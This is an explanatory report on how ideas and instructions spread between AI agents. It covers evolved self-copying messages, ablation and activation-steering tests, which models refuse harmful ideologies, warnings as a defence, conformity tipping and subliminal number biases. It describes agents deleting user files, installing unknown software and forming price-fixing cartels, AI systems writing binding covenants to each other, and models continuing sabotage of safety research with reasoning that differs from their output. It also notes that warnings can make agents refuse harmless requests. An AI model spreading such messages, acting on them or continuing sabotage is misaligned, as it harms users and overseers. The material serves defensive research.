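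In one conversation, a Claude Sonnet model and Grok invented a colour that stood for mutual recognition between AIs and wrote a covenant to honour it. Without being asked, they then wrote a text in the form of a self-spreading idea, meant to bind any AI that read it. The Claude model soon remarked that the two were stuck in a loop, and the conversation dwindled to a few repeated symbols. The post reports no test of whether the text would have persuaded another agent.

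The messages that Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved sound much alike, even when they are about whales or national power. The researchers list six recurring themes, including consciousness and persistence, resonance and echoes, and science fiction in which agents are "nodes" that must align one another. Similar themes appear in personas that have spread through human users.

These themes could be common because they help an idea spread, or because Kimi K2.5, the model that wrote the messages, tends to write that way. To separate the two explanations, the researchers asked Kimi for new messages and kept them all, without selection. They used the original request and then a reworded one that left out cues such as the mention of agents losing their context. A Claude model recorded which themes each message contained.

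| Theme | New messages, reworded request | New messages, original request | Successful evolved messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, echoes, waves | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| Protocols and order | 99% | 85% | 93% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Invented technical language | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| Agents as "nodes" | 85% | 86% | 79% |
| A coming unity | 45% | 50% | 14% |

A theme that selection favoured should be more common in the last column than in the one before it. Most themes were about equally common in both, and the theme of a coming unity became much rarer. So most of the themes came from the writer. The request also mattered, because consciousness and persistence fell from 96% to 53% when Kimi was no longer told about lost contexts. Several other models produced similar themes when asked for such messages. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with consciousness or persistence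 in only 1% of its messages, and the researchers don't know why.

But the comparison can't show that the themes are useless, because a theme that is already in 96% of new messages has almost no room to become more common, however much it helps. Researchers have to remove a theme to find out whether it helps.

### Taking the themes out

Papadopoulos and colleagues first did this with the coding teams, using Gemini 3 Flash. They had a model rewrite each message without the themes. Because any rewriting might damage a carefully tuned text, they also tested a control version, rewritten around two of the themes. Both versions usually spread less well than the original. The version without the themes did worse than the control, particularly when the ideology was harmful.

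In the virus chain, they tested messages with the themes removed over five hops and also ran new searches in which Kimi had to avoid the themes. Removing the themes made little difference to how well the harmless ideologies spread, but the harmful ones generally spread less well. American dominance was an exception and spread better without them. Messages that called for an action did about as well overall without the themes, though the cryptocurrency message did much worse with Gemini 3 Flash. Some of the new searches found messages that spread well with few traces of the themes.

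The themes therefore seem to help ideas spread somewhat, mainly harmful ones, but an idea can spread without them. The size of the effect is uncertain because results varied a lot between runs and the rewriting rarely removed every trace of the themes. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Mystical language may make a harmful aim easier for a model to accept, or the model may link such language so closely with spreading that an agent using it becomes more likely to contact others.

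They tested the second explanation by changing models' internal activity directly. They took messages full of the themes and had a model write plain counterparts with the same belief and the same goal of spreading it. They then recorded the average activity in one layer of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-32B as each model responded under the two kinds of message. The difference gives a direction in the model's activity:

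*v* = average activity with themes − average activity without them.

In both models, *v* resembled the directions for melancholy and for personas such as an oracle or an echo, and pointed away from the direction for a student persona. The researchers gave an agent an unrelated passion, such as a love of books, and a tool for messaging other agents. They then asked the agent what it wanted to do and added a multiple of *v* to its activations while it answered. The larger the multiple, the more often the agent sent a message, until Gemma's output became incoherent.

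This is evidence of causation, because the researchers changed the activity and the behaviour changed as a result. But it doesn't show which feature of the messages was responsible. If the themed messages also urged agents to spread the idea more forcefully than the plain ones did, *v* would include that urging, which would produce the same result even if resonance and consciousness had no effect. A cleaner test would derive *v* from mystical texts that never mention sharing. The experiment also counted messages sent rather than agents persuaded, and it used two models that were not the main subjects of the spreading experiments.

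### When drift becomes adaptation

An idea should eventually drift less among agents that all run the same model. Each retelling changes it in the same direction, so it can settle into a form that further retelling hardly alters, as the news story did after about 20 steps. In a mixed population, each model may change the idea in a different direction. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect ideologies to be harder to preserve in such populations, but they have not tested this. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) uses a design that could test it, in which two different models take turns translating a text.

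Longer-lived agents could reduce drift because each would have time to recruit more others, so an idea would need fewer retellings to spread as widely. If each holder recruits two others before it loses the idea, the tenth generation is the first with more than 1,000 holders. If each recruits ten, the third generation has 1,000. If each retelling preserves 90% of the content, 73% remains after three retellings and 35% after ten. However, long life also causes some drift, because an agent that repeatedly condenses its memory file, as those in the AI Village do, is retelling the idea to itself.

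Exact copying prevents most changes, but agents sometimes edit a text before they store it, and some edits help it spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran their four action messages through 20 hops with 20 newcomers at each. Between hops they deleted everything except the identity file, so they had only one text to compare. All four messages survived. Edited versions of two of them appeared and died out, and most of the final copies of those two matched the original. The message about installing software settled into a shortened form. The cryptocurrency message split into two families, one of which shared little wording with the original.

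The researchers then tested each surviving version on 50 new agents. Some edited versions of the cryptocurrency and installation messages spread better than the originals. Many of the surviving edits made the text look more trustworthy or less pushy, and some copies of the cryptocurrency message invited readers to change it. The agents made these edits themselves, and the versions that the next agents adopted stayed in the chain, without a search algorithm choosing them. With 50 encounters, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

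Even a modest advantage compounds over many hops. Suppose newcomers adopt the original 50% of the time and an edited version 60% of the time. The ratio of edited to original copies then grows by a factor of 1.2 per hop, or about 38 over 20 hops. In a large population, the edited version would go from 5% of copies to about two thirds. In a chain of 20 newcomers, though, it might start with a single holder who meets two of them. It would then have a 16% chance of disappearing at the next hop.

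Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, studied this contest between luck and advantage in a simpler setting, where GPT-4o agents had to settle on a name for something. In the mathematical model, each agent has a set of probabilities *x* for the possible names. A speaker picks a name *y* according to its own probabilities, and the listener moves towards it:

*x* → (1 − α)*x* + α*y*,

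where α is how strongly one message sways the listener. A name that someone happens to pick early becomes evidence for the next agent, so a population with no preference still ends up agreeing. The number of rounds this takes grows in proportion to the population, which gives a weak shared preference more time to decide the outcome. The experiments matched this. Among 8 agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run, but among 800 it was consistently "Cat".

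Choosing a name is much easier than adopting and storing an idea that an agent might refuse, so the numbers don't apply to such ideas. If the same principle holds, a small team will often lose a catchier version of an idea by chance, while a large network of agents running one model will tend to find and keep it. The large network would also produce more edited copies to select from.

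## Which agents take up an idea and which refuse

An idea can last in a file, reach many agents and keep its wording, but still die out because those agents refuse it. How often they refuse depends on the model they run, what adopting the idea would require them to do, and what else is in their context when they encounter it.

### Refusing the content and refusing the copying

In the coding-team experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues tried the AI supremacy idea on six models. It spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The harmless idea of AI welfare spread among all the models except DeepSeek V3.2, whose agents never wrote it into their memory files. The researchers think this was mainly due to a lack of ability, so it was probably not a refusal.

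These results suggested that more capable models might be better at resisting harmful ideas. In the virus chain, however, GPT-5.4 took up the messages about as readily as Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model. Those messages contained instructions to take a concrete action, such as installing software or deleting files.

| Model | AI supremacy (coding team) | AI welfare (coding team) | Messages that call for an action (virus chain) |
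|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Did not spread | Spread | Did not spread |
| GPT-5.4 | Did not spread | Spread | Spread about as well as with Haiku 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Did not spread | Spread | Spread |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Spread | Spread |

Capability alone therefore predicts resistance poorly. A better explanation may be that models refuse for two separate reasons. GPT-5.4 and Haiku 4.5 seem to have judged mainly what a message promoted, so they rejected messages promoting AI supremacy but agreed to copy and forward a text whose purpose looked acceptable. Sonnet 4.6 also objected to the copying itself. When the researchers put an action message in a Sonnet agent's identity file, the agent deleted it and warned its partner. The researchers then searched for harmless action messages that Sonnet would spread, but found none. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as resistant, and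 one of its agents told a partner that it would refuse to set up self-copying even if the content were harmless. Gemini's resistance began to weaken when its identity file was empty.

Sonnet took up AI welfare in the coding team despite its objection. This may be because an agent there counted as an adopter if its memory file argued for the idea, whether or not it had agreed to pass on a text.

The comparison also depends on which model each message was made for. The researchers tuned the harmful ideologies on Gemini 3 Flash because every attempt to tune them on Haiku 4.5 had failed. So Haiku resisted messages designed to persuade it, while GPT-5.4 faced only messages designed for another model. The researchers tuned the action messages on Haiku, but GPT-5.4 took them up about as often as Haiku did. Messages tuned on GPT-5.4 might spread even more easily among its agents.

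None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, and the evidence on newer ones comes from related tests. In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the model as harder to misuse than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts. An identity file is part of the system prompt, so this slight increase in susceptibility concerns the same situation in which Sonnet 4.6 firmly resisted. Developers therefore can't assume that a model's resistance will carry over to its successor, though this result doesn't show that Sonnet 5 would spread such ideas.

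A model that resists an attack in a single encounter may not resist it in a network. In a simulated marketplace, Microsoft found that prompt injection often worked on smaller models such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-4b, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. But *Red-teaming a network of agents* (Microsoft Research, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which single malicious messages spread from agent to agent, and even GPT-5 struggled. A model can also be much more resistant than another without being resistant enough to stop the spread. The attack in *AgentWorm* (2026) succeeded in 84% of attempts on MiniMax-M2.5 and 40% on Kimi-K2.5, but with five contacts per round, even a 40% success rate means that each compromised agent compromises two more on average.

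### Why harmful ideas spread less well

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a text that gets a model to comply anyway, and Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that a harmful self-spreading idea is essentially a jailbreak. Any defense against jailbreaks therefore also makes harmful ideas harder to spread.

Better training should slow a self-spreading idea even more than it slows an ordinary attacker. Someone attacking a single model can rewrite the text after each refusal and needs only one success. For an idea to keep spreading, each new agent has to accept it, and agents usually pass on the text as they received it. If better training cuts the chance of acceptance from 50% to 25%, a single attempt is half as likely to work, but the chance that four agents in a row accept the idea drops from about 6% to 0.4%.

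This protection works only when the model recognises the harm. Haiku 4.5 rejected every harmful ideology, yet it spread a message that led agents to delete a user's files. Every successful action message presented the action as useful in some way, and agents that accepted the reason were also more willing to pass the message on. A routine-looking chore is harder to recognise as harmful than an openly stated doctrine of AI dominance, because whether the chore does harm depends on facts that the agent may not check.

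When a message told agents to install a program from an unknown source, some inspected the script instead of running it. Some of these agents still saved the message and its instructions for spreading it, so they counted as adopters even though they had not carried out the action exactly as told. An agent can therefore be careful about its own computer and still pass the idea to less careful agents.

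The researchers also tried to create a message that would lead agents to give away secrets. They had some success with Gemini 3 Flash, but repeated attempts with Haiku 4.5 failed completely. This may not mean that Haiku is immune, because the main search also failed to find a file-deletion message that worked on Haiku, and the second method, using Claude Code, found one. A better search might likewise have found a secrets message that worked.

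This kind of training doesn't teach agents to resist harmless ideas, but those ideas can still distract them from their work. A team of agents could abandon its task to design software for whales without breaking any rule its developer trained it to follow.

### Busy agents and wary agents

The same model can accept a message in one situation and reject it in another. Papadopoulos and colleagues repeated the virus chain with the action messages under six changed conditions. In the standard version, newcomers had OpenClaw's default identity file and no particular task.

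**Empty identity file.** When the researchers replaced the default text in the identity file with a line saying the agent's identity was not yet defined, agents took up the messages more often. The change removes some reasons for caution and leaves less text to compete with the idea in the next session.

**Set personality.** Other newcomers had a complete character, chosen at random from five that included a pirate, a Zen master and a software architect, but this did not protect them. One pirate agent installed the software, saved the message and promised to pass it on, all in pirate speech. A personality like this probably affects how an agent talks but not what it refuses, so a full identity file is no safer than an empty one unless its contents are relevant to the request.

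Agents with a programming task and a tool for fetching spread the messages less, mainly because old project files distracted the agents that held the messages.

**Social-media framing.** The researchers told agents they had signed up to an agent network and should use the session to talk to the agents they met. This encouraged conversation, but adoption fell substantially. One agent replied that it couldn't verify who its partner was and that passing on an unchecked text would multiply the risk. It was willing to look at the recommended software separately, but not to store the instructions in its identity file.

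**Messages that the agent must fetch.** Normally, a partner's message appeared in the agent's context where a user's requests would, labeled with the sender's name. In this version, the agent learned only that a message had arrived and had to use a tool to read it. The change matters in principle because developers train models to follow their users and to treat tool results as information rather than instructions. The researchers draw no separate conclusion about this change.

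**Explicit warning.** A paragraph about self-spreading ideas at the end of the default identity file stopped the action messages completely.

Giving agents a task or a warning reduces spread, but a task may only delay it. A busy agent may have no objection to the idea, and it still has the text in its files, so it may act on it in a later session when it has less to do. A wary agent refuses the text, never stores it and may warn its partner.

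Even while agents are busy, distraction also does not reliably keep them from taking up an idea. The Haiku team that took up the whale idea had plenty of tasks too. Work cannot distract agents from an idea that is part of that work. The AI Village agents that exaggerated a charity's interest in their web tool were doing their job, which was to promote the tool.

More capable agents may be harder to distract. An agent that can track several goals over a long session is more useful to its owner, but it is also less likely to forget an instruction it read at the start. Distrust is a safer protection than distraction because it doesn't weaken in this way.

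### One paragraph of warning

An agent given the warning is told that some other agents carry self-spreading ideas, and is asked to recognise, refuse and help to stop these ideas. The warning includes a simple test: a request to do something and pass the request on to the next agent is one of these ideas. A model generated the one-paragraph warning in one attempt, and Papadopoulos and colleagues used it without refinement.

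They then tried to defeat the warning. They gave it to Haiku 4.5 agents and reran their automated search for each of the action messages. The model that rewrote the messages had access to the full conversations, which showed that the warning was the obstacle. Over 15 generations, the search tried more than 150 messages, and none spread beyond one hop. In the vast majority of cases, the first holder could not persuade anyone. Occasionally a newcomer carried out the action but refused to pass it on, so the spread stopped but that newcomer was not protected.

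Many of the warned agents also persuaded the holder to give up the idea. One former holder rewrote its identity file to record that another agent had caught the problem. It added a note for its later sessions to be more sceptical and consult others when unsure.

This makes a warning useful even if only some agents have it. Let *w* be the share of agents that refuse an idea, either because of a warning or because of the model they run. If a holder meets *k* new agents and persuades a share *p* of those that are open to the idea, then

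*R* = *k* × *p* × (1 − *w*).

Spread stops growing once *w* is above 1 − 1/(*kp*). With *p* at 50%, a third of agents must refuse if each holder meets three others, two thirds if it meets six, and 90% if it meets twenty. Agents that talk holders out of the idea lower these thresholds. Suppose half of all agents carry the warning, and each holder meets six agents unless it is talked out of the idea first. If warned agents only refuse, *R* is 1.5 and the idea still grows. If they also talk half of the holders they meet out of the idea, *R* drops to about 0.8 and the idea dies out.

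The formula assumes that refusing agents are spread evenly through the network. But one company may warn all its agents while another warns none, and an idea could still take over the second company's agents. The cures also depend on the same weakness that spread the idea, which is that holders let agents they have just met talk them into rewriting their identity files.

The search for messages that persuade warned agents was thorough in some respects, but it covered only Haiku 4.5 and only messages that call for an action. Like the search for posts on Clawstagram, it could miss messages that rarely succeed. A message that persuades 5% of warned agents would have only about a 2% chance of getting through two hops of three encounters each. It could still spread on a network where each agent holding it meets more than twenty new agents, if the agents it persuaded also passed it on. The one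 message known to persuade warned agents at about that rate got no further than the first hop.

The warning may have worked so well because it describes the open request to spread that every successful message contained. The researchers therefore believe that defenders have a large advantage, and that a small change to the warning would defeat most attempts to evade it. They don't rule out a message that gets an agent to ignore its system prompt, including the warning. They also compare Sonnet 4.6 to a model that always has the warning, since its training seems to have taught it that self-copying ideas are generally harmful. A search against Sonnet agents with empty identity files ended the same way as the search against Haiku agents with the warning.

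Written instructions also help models handle ordinary harmful requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled them better in the Claude app, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than without a system prompt.

### What suspicion costs

A warned agent may also refuse requests it should follow. People at work often ask a colleague to do something and pass the request on, for instance when a naming rule changes or an urgent repair affects several projects. The warning's simple test would count such a request as a self-spreading idea. The experiments with the warning measured how well ideas spread, but not how well agents worked together afterwards.

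*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested older OpenAI models in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents with different roles. Once the agents had started work, the researchers sent one of them an instruction meant to cause sabotage and recorded whether the agent in charge of the laboratory robot eventually carried it out. They ran 36 simulations for each model and defence, using 12 different malicious instructions. In a separate test, they gave agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how many the agents accepted.

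The researchers compared written warnings with what they called vaccines, false memories in which the agent had already received a malicious message and handled it safely. Each defence had a passive version, meant only to make the agent refuse such messages, and an active version that also had it alert other agents.

| Defence | Simulations without sabotage | Unusual but harmless requests accepted |
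|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive written warning | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active written warning | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive false memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active false memory | 90.0% | 87.6% |

These averages over five models suggest that an example of good judgement can work as well as a general instruction to be suspicious, while letting agents accept many more requests. The false memories concerned a different kind of attack from the one in the test, so the agents were not simply recognising a familiar request. The gap between 87.8% and 90.0% is too small to mean much with this number of runs, but the difference in accepted requests is large.

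Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, written warnings raised the share of simulations without sabotage from 80.6% to 100%, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with the passive warning and 16.7% with the active one. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of simulations without sabotage fell from 86.1% to 72.2% and 66.7% with the warnings. A warning that works perfectly on Haiku 4.5 may therefore do little to protect another model, or may make it refuse harmless requests.

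Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation. An agent that refuses strange requests might still do its normal work well. Unlike the messages in the virus chain, the malicious instructions in their laboratory didn't ask agents to copy the text exactly, and agents mostly passed them on in their own words. The general warnings also reduced this kind of spread but didn't stop it.

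Stronger models may manage to be careful without becoming so uncooperative. In its August 2026 study of agents working together, Anthropic gave a model a series of decisions about things it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts sent overlapping reports, and one lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the model that a scout might be unreliable, but it could find out by comparing reports. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models dropped to 62%.

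A second test rewarded trust. Each agent in a group of four had some of the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four had pointed to the wrong option, so the group had to listen to members who knew something the others didn't. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Making an agent more suspicious of everyone would help in the first test but hurt in the second, so the fact that Mythos 5 did best in both suggests that it was better at working out whom to believe.

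Neither test involved a self-spreading idea. A model can catch a lie about a route by comparing it with another scout's report, but no report will show whether whales or AI systems deserve more concern. Better fact-checking may therefore protect agents from false claims without changing how they respond to a new aim.

### Persuasion and scepticism as models improve

Future agents will be better at arguing and probably also at spotting bad arguments. Papadopoulos and colleagues regard the balance between these abilities as crucial to whether the threat grows. Researchers have mostly studied this balance in older models, using arguments about opinions or facts, where the listener does not have to store or pass on anything.

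*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) tested different persuaders on the same listener, a small Llama model. Larger models such as DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o shifted its opinions more than other models did. Persuasion was also disproportionately more effective when the persuader had three rounds to adapt instead of one. This matters for the virus chain, where a holder has ten turns with each newcomer, and even more for colleagues that work together for weeks.

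An experiment with a fixed listener can't show whether scepticism keeps pace with persuasiveness. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) varied both sides, using four sizes of Qwen 1.5 from 1.8 billion to 14 billion parameters. The size of the sceptic affected the outcome far more than the size of the persuader, though the relationship was not linear. More sophisticated arguments didn't help against a model that couldn't follow them or one that was already resistant. Some very weak models may therefore resist persuasion only because they can't follow the argument, and improving them could at first make them easier to persuade. According to *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), earlier work by Zhao and colleagues found that larger models and those that reason before answering are harder to persuade.

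These studies give some reason to hope that scepticism will keep pace with persuasiveness when every agent in a network moves to a better model. But they tested small or old models, and GPT-5.4, which readily spread the action messages, is a clear exception. The outlook is worse for mixed networks, where highly persuasive agents interact with agents that are easily persuaded. Companies already save money by giving routine work to cheaper models, and many people will keep running old agents without updating them.

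A stronger model may also try to influence other agents more often. In business simulations by the testing company Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* suggests that the difference could be because Fable 5 was much more active with other agents, sending them roughly six times as many messages. The cartel partners also stood to profit, which most agents that hear a new ideology do not. Even so, if an older model raises an idea in half of its encounters and a newer one raises it in all of them, the newer model will spread the idea at twice the rate even if it is no more convincing.

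How people use agents could also weaken resistance. The most susceptible agents in the virus chain were general-purpose ones that started up with no task and little in their identity files. Personal assistants that start on a schedule and look for something useful to do are similar, and they are becoming more common. An owner can reduce the risk by giving an agent a specific job and a sensible warning, but an assistant set up in a few minutes will probably run on default text. Training agents to defer more to each other would also weaken their resistance.

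Subtler messages would avoid much of the resistance described here, because Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the warned Haiku agents all reacted to an explicit request for copying. *Thought Virus* provides a small example of influence without such a request. Weckbecker and colleagues gave one agent in a network of six a hidden bias, which weakened as it passed through the network but was still measurable in the other agents.

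## Spread without an instruction to spread: conformity and subliminal signals

The warning that stopped the action messages tells agents to look for any message that asks them to do something and pass the request on. Ideas can also spread among agents without such a request, and then the warning gives agents little to look for. An agent may adopt a view because most others hold it, pick up a preference from text that seems unrelated to it, or continue a plan that an earlier agent began.

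### Following the majority

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied groups in which agents saw each other's opinions but never argued. A typical group had 50 agents running the same model, each starting with one of two opposed positions, such as renewable energy or fossil fuels. At every step, the software picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 agents' positions, and asked which position it wanted to support. Agents had no memory of earlier steps, including their own last answer, and the prompt gave them no reason to agree with anyone.

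The researchers used nine models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, and two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They measured how agents chose between 100 pairs of positions, most of them political and a few as trivial as cats and dogs. Let *m* be the share of agents that support position A minus the share that support position B, so that *m* is 1 if all support A and −1 if all support B. For almost all the models and pairs, the chance that an agent chooses A fits the formula

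*P*(A) = ½{1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]},

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and at zero they choose at random. The number *h* is the model's own bias, which is positive if it leans towards A. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, whose atoms tend to line up both with each other and with an outside field.

With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, agents mildly prefer A and choose it about 60% of the time when the group is evenly split. As A gains a lead, agents become more likely to choose it, and the group settles with about 99% on A. But if 90% of agents start on B, *m* is −0.8 and an agent chooses A only 6% of the time. The group then settles with about 97% on B, even though every agent would lean towards A if the others were evenly split. The group settles on B if more than about 60% of agents start there.

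A group can get stuck like this only if β is above 1 and the bias is weak enough. The condition is

|*h*| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

With β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. A group with a bias of 0.1 can therefore get stuck on the less favored position, while a group with a bias of 0.3 ends up at A wherever it starts.

Real models behaved in both ways. Groups running Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always settled on the first. When 70% of agents started on the second, some runs settled on the first and others on the second, and when 90% did, virtually all runs stayed on the second. The same model always ended up supporting renewable energy, whatever the starting split, and groups running Llama 3.1 8B did not get stuck on the gender question. De Marzo and colleagues used the fitted values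 of β and *h* to estimate that groups could get stuck on the less favoured side for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5 Mini. They checked this on 20 pairs per model by starting groups with 95% of agents on the less favoured side, and the formula correctly separated the pairs where groups stayed stuck from those where they recovered.

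They call a stuck group "misaligned", but here the word means only that the group settled on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. A group that leans towards dogs and ends up on cats would count. The agents only stated their opinions and did not act on them. Models that can reason before answering had that ability switched off or set to its minimum, and an agent that sees two short labels and a list of votes has little to go on besides the votes. The experiment is good evidence that testing agents one at a time can give the wrong answer about a group, but much weaker evidence that a majority could lead agents to do something harmful that they would refuse to do alone.

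### How many agents it takes to tip a group

A group can also get stuck on a position because someone pushed it there. De Marzo and colleagues added "stubborn" agents that always supported one position, and later removed them. In the example above, where the group had settled on A, the theory predicts that 15 stubborn supporters of B are enough to tip 50 ordinary agents. When the 15 leave, the group stays on B, because each agent sees a majority for B. Tipping it back takes only six stubborn supporters of A, because the agents' own bias favors A. With no stubborn agents present, the group's position depends on its history, even though the agents have no memory.

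In the experiment with Gemma 3 27B, 35 stubborn agents moved a group of 50 to "biological sex classification", and the group stayed there after those agents had gone. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents produced only a temporary shift. The tipping points measured across the models generally matched those predicted from β and *h*. For some pairs, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough to tip it.

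An agent responds to the opinions it sees, which may differ from those the group holds. A minority that posts more often can therefore have the influence of a larger one. If agents in the example judged the majority by counting posts, five stubborn agents that each posted three times as often as the others would have as much influence as 15. On Moltbook, four accounts wrote about a third of the early comments. Even without a group, someone could show a single agent an invented list of peers who all agree.

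Similar tipping happens when agents have to settle on a convention. In a 2025 experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, published in *Science Advances*, groups of agents developed shared names for things without central direction. The researchers tested three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Baronchelli's university, City St George's in London, groups could develop a bias towards one name that came from the agents' interactions and not from any individual agent. Small groups of agents committed to a different name could then tip everyone else towards it.

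*Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that the number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varies with the model, the size of the population, and which convention is established. The example shows the last of these effects, with 15 agents needed in one direction and six in the other. In small populations, the number also varies a lot from run to run. It can rise or fall as the population grows, then levels off at a fixed share of the population. An operator who tests a team of ten therefore can't assume that the same share of committed agents would tip a network of a thousand.

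City St George's reports that groups running the same model on the same task can adopt opposite conventions only because one group is larger. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that interaction can strengthen individual agents' biases, override them or create new ones. Above a certain group size, chance has little effect and the starting mix determines the result.

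### Numbers that carry a preference

When an opinion spreads by conformity, anyone can read it in the agents' messages, but *Thought Virus* describes a case where the messages never mention it. Weckbecker and colleagues used the fact that a model told to favour a particular number may also start to favour something unrelated. For example, Qwen2.5-7B became more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal when its system prompt told it to love the number 613. The researchers tried every number from 000 to 999 and kept the ten with the strongest effect for each of ten animals.

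They then set up six agents in a line. The first had the system prompt about the number and a request to share its love of the number. The other five had ordinary system prompts. Each agent wrote a message to the next, and in a second layout the conversation also travelled back up the line to the first agent. Afterwards, the researchers gave each agent the messages it had sent or received and asked for its favourite animal 200 times. They repeated this for 20 conversations per number and discarded the less than 1% of conversations in which an agent had named the animal.

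Talking about any number can change an agent's answers, so the experiment included the same test with ten random numbers. The table shows how many times more often agents named the target animal after talking about the linked numbers than after random ones, averaged over the ten linked numbers.

| Agent's place in the line | Lion | Chimpanzee | Kangaroo | Elephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (told to love the number) | 20.2 | 217.3 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
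| Second | 6.3 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| Third | 5.0 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Fourth | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Fifth | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Sixth | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The largest effects shrank most at the first hop and then faded more slowly. The difference from random numbers was still statistically significant for six animals at the fourth agent and for three at the sixth. Sending the conversation back up the line made no significant difference. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed a similar pattern in the probabilities it assigned to the animals' names.

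The ratios make the effect look larger than it was. With the strongest number, the first agent named the lion 1,386 times as often as an untouched model did. Since the first agent can't have named it in more than 100% of its answers, the untouched model must have named it in less than about 0.07%. The sixth agent named it 9.4 times as often as the untouched model, which is still less than 0.7% of answers.

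The effect on truthfulness was also small. Weckbecker and colleagues put three agents in a line and tested them on 684 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. They compared ten numbers that had made the model most truthful in earlier tests with ten that had made it least truthful. The gap in accuracy was 1.0 percentage points for the first agent, 0.6 for the second and 0.4, or about three questions, for the third. Discussing either kind of number lowered accuracy more, from 78.7% with a neutral system prompt to averages between 70.8% and 74.2%.

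One explanation for the link between a number and an animal is that a model has far more words than internal dimensions to represent them. The representations overlap, so making one word more likely can also make an unrelated word slightly more likely. *Thought Virus* credits this explanation to Zur and colleagues but notes later evidence that it is incomplete. Subliminal learning through fine-tuning may have a related cause, but here the model's weights never change and the bias enters only through its context.

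The overlaps come from a model's own training, so 613 may be linked to lions in one model and to nothing in another. Weckbecker and colleagues therefore expect the hidden preference to appear only in agents that run the model the number was chosen for. A network of different models might not stop it completely, because an agent running a different model could pass on the preference for 613 without changing its own preference in animals, and a later agent running the original model could then start to prefer lions. Weckbecker and colleagues have not tested this.

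A number is also easy to keep intact. An agent can reword the rest of a message and still write "613", much as the name of the town survived 100 retellings of the news story. Paraphrasing messages between agents, which can break attacks that depend on exact wording, might therefore not help. Only the link to the animal was hidden in these messages. The first agent was instructed to share its love of a number, and a reader would see agents openly promoting that number for no obvious reason.

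### Continuing what another agent began

An agent often starts from work already under way. It may take over a task from another model, or read a memory file describing the goal of an earlier session. If the earlier work was misaligned, the new agent can stop, quietly return to the proper task, or carry on.

In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measured how often models continue sabotage already under way. The models worked as research agents inside an AI company. A separate model had written histories in which the agent reasoned about sabotaging safety research and began to do it. The testers cut these histories off at various points and let the tested model continue. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%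 and Claude Opus 4.7 in none.

None of the four models started any sabotage on its own in the same set of scenarios, so a test of spontaneous misbehaviour alone would have missed the difference between them. When Mythos Preview continued a history that included reasoning about sabotage, its reasoning didn't match its visible output in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know why. All four models could tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, so they might behave differently in real use.

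*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan et al., 2026) reports a broader test with 500 artificial histories of serious misconduct, such as accessing data without permission. Each model saw a history as its own earlier work and wrote one more step. GPT-5.2 continued the misconduct in about 6% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 24% and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in about 42%. Release date predicted these results better than model size did. Most models mentioned that something had gone wrong in fewer than 10% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.5 did so most often, in about 48%. A model that returns to its task without comment doesn't spread the misconduct further, but it leaves the history for the next agent to read.

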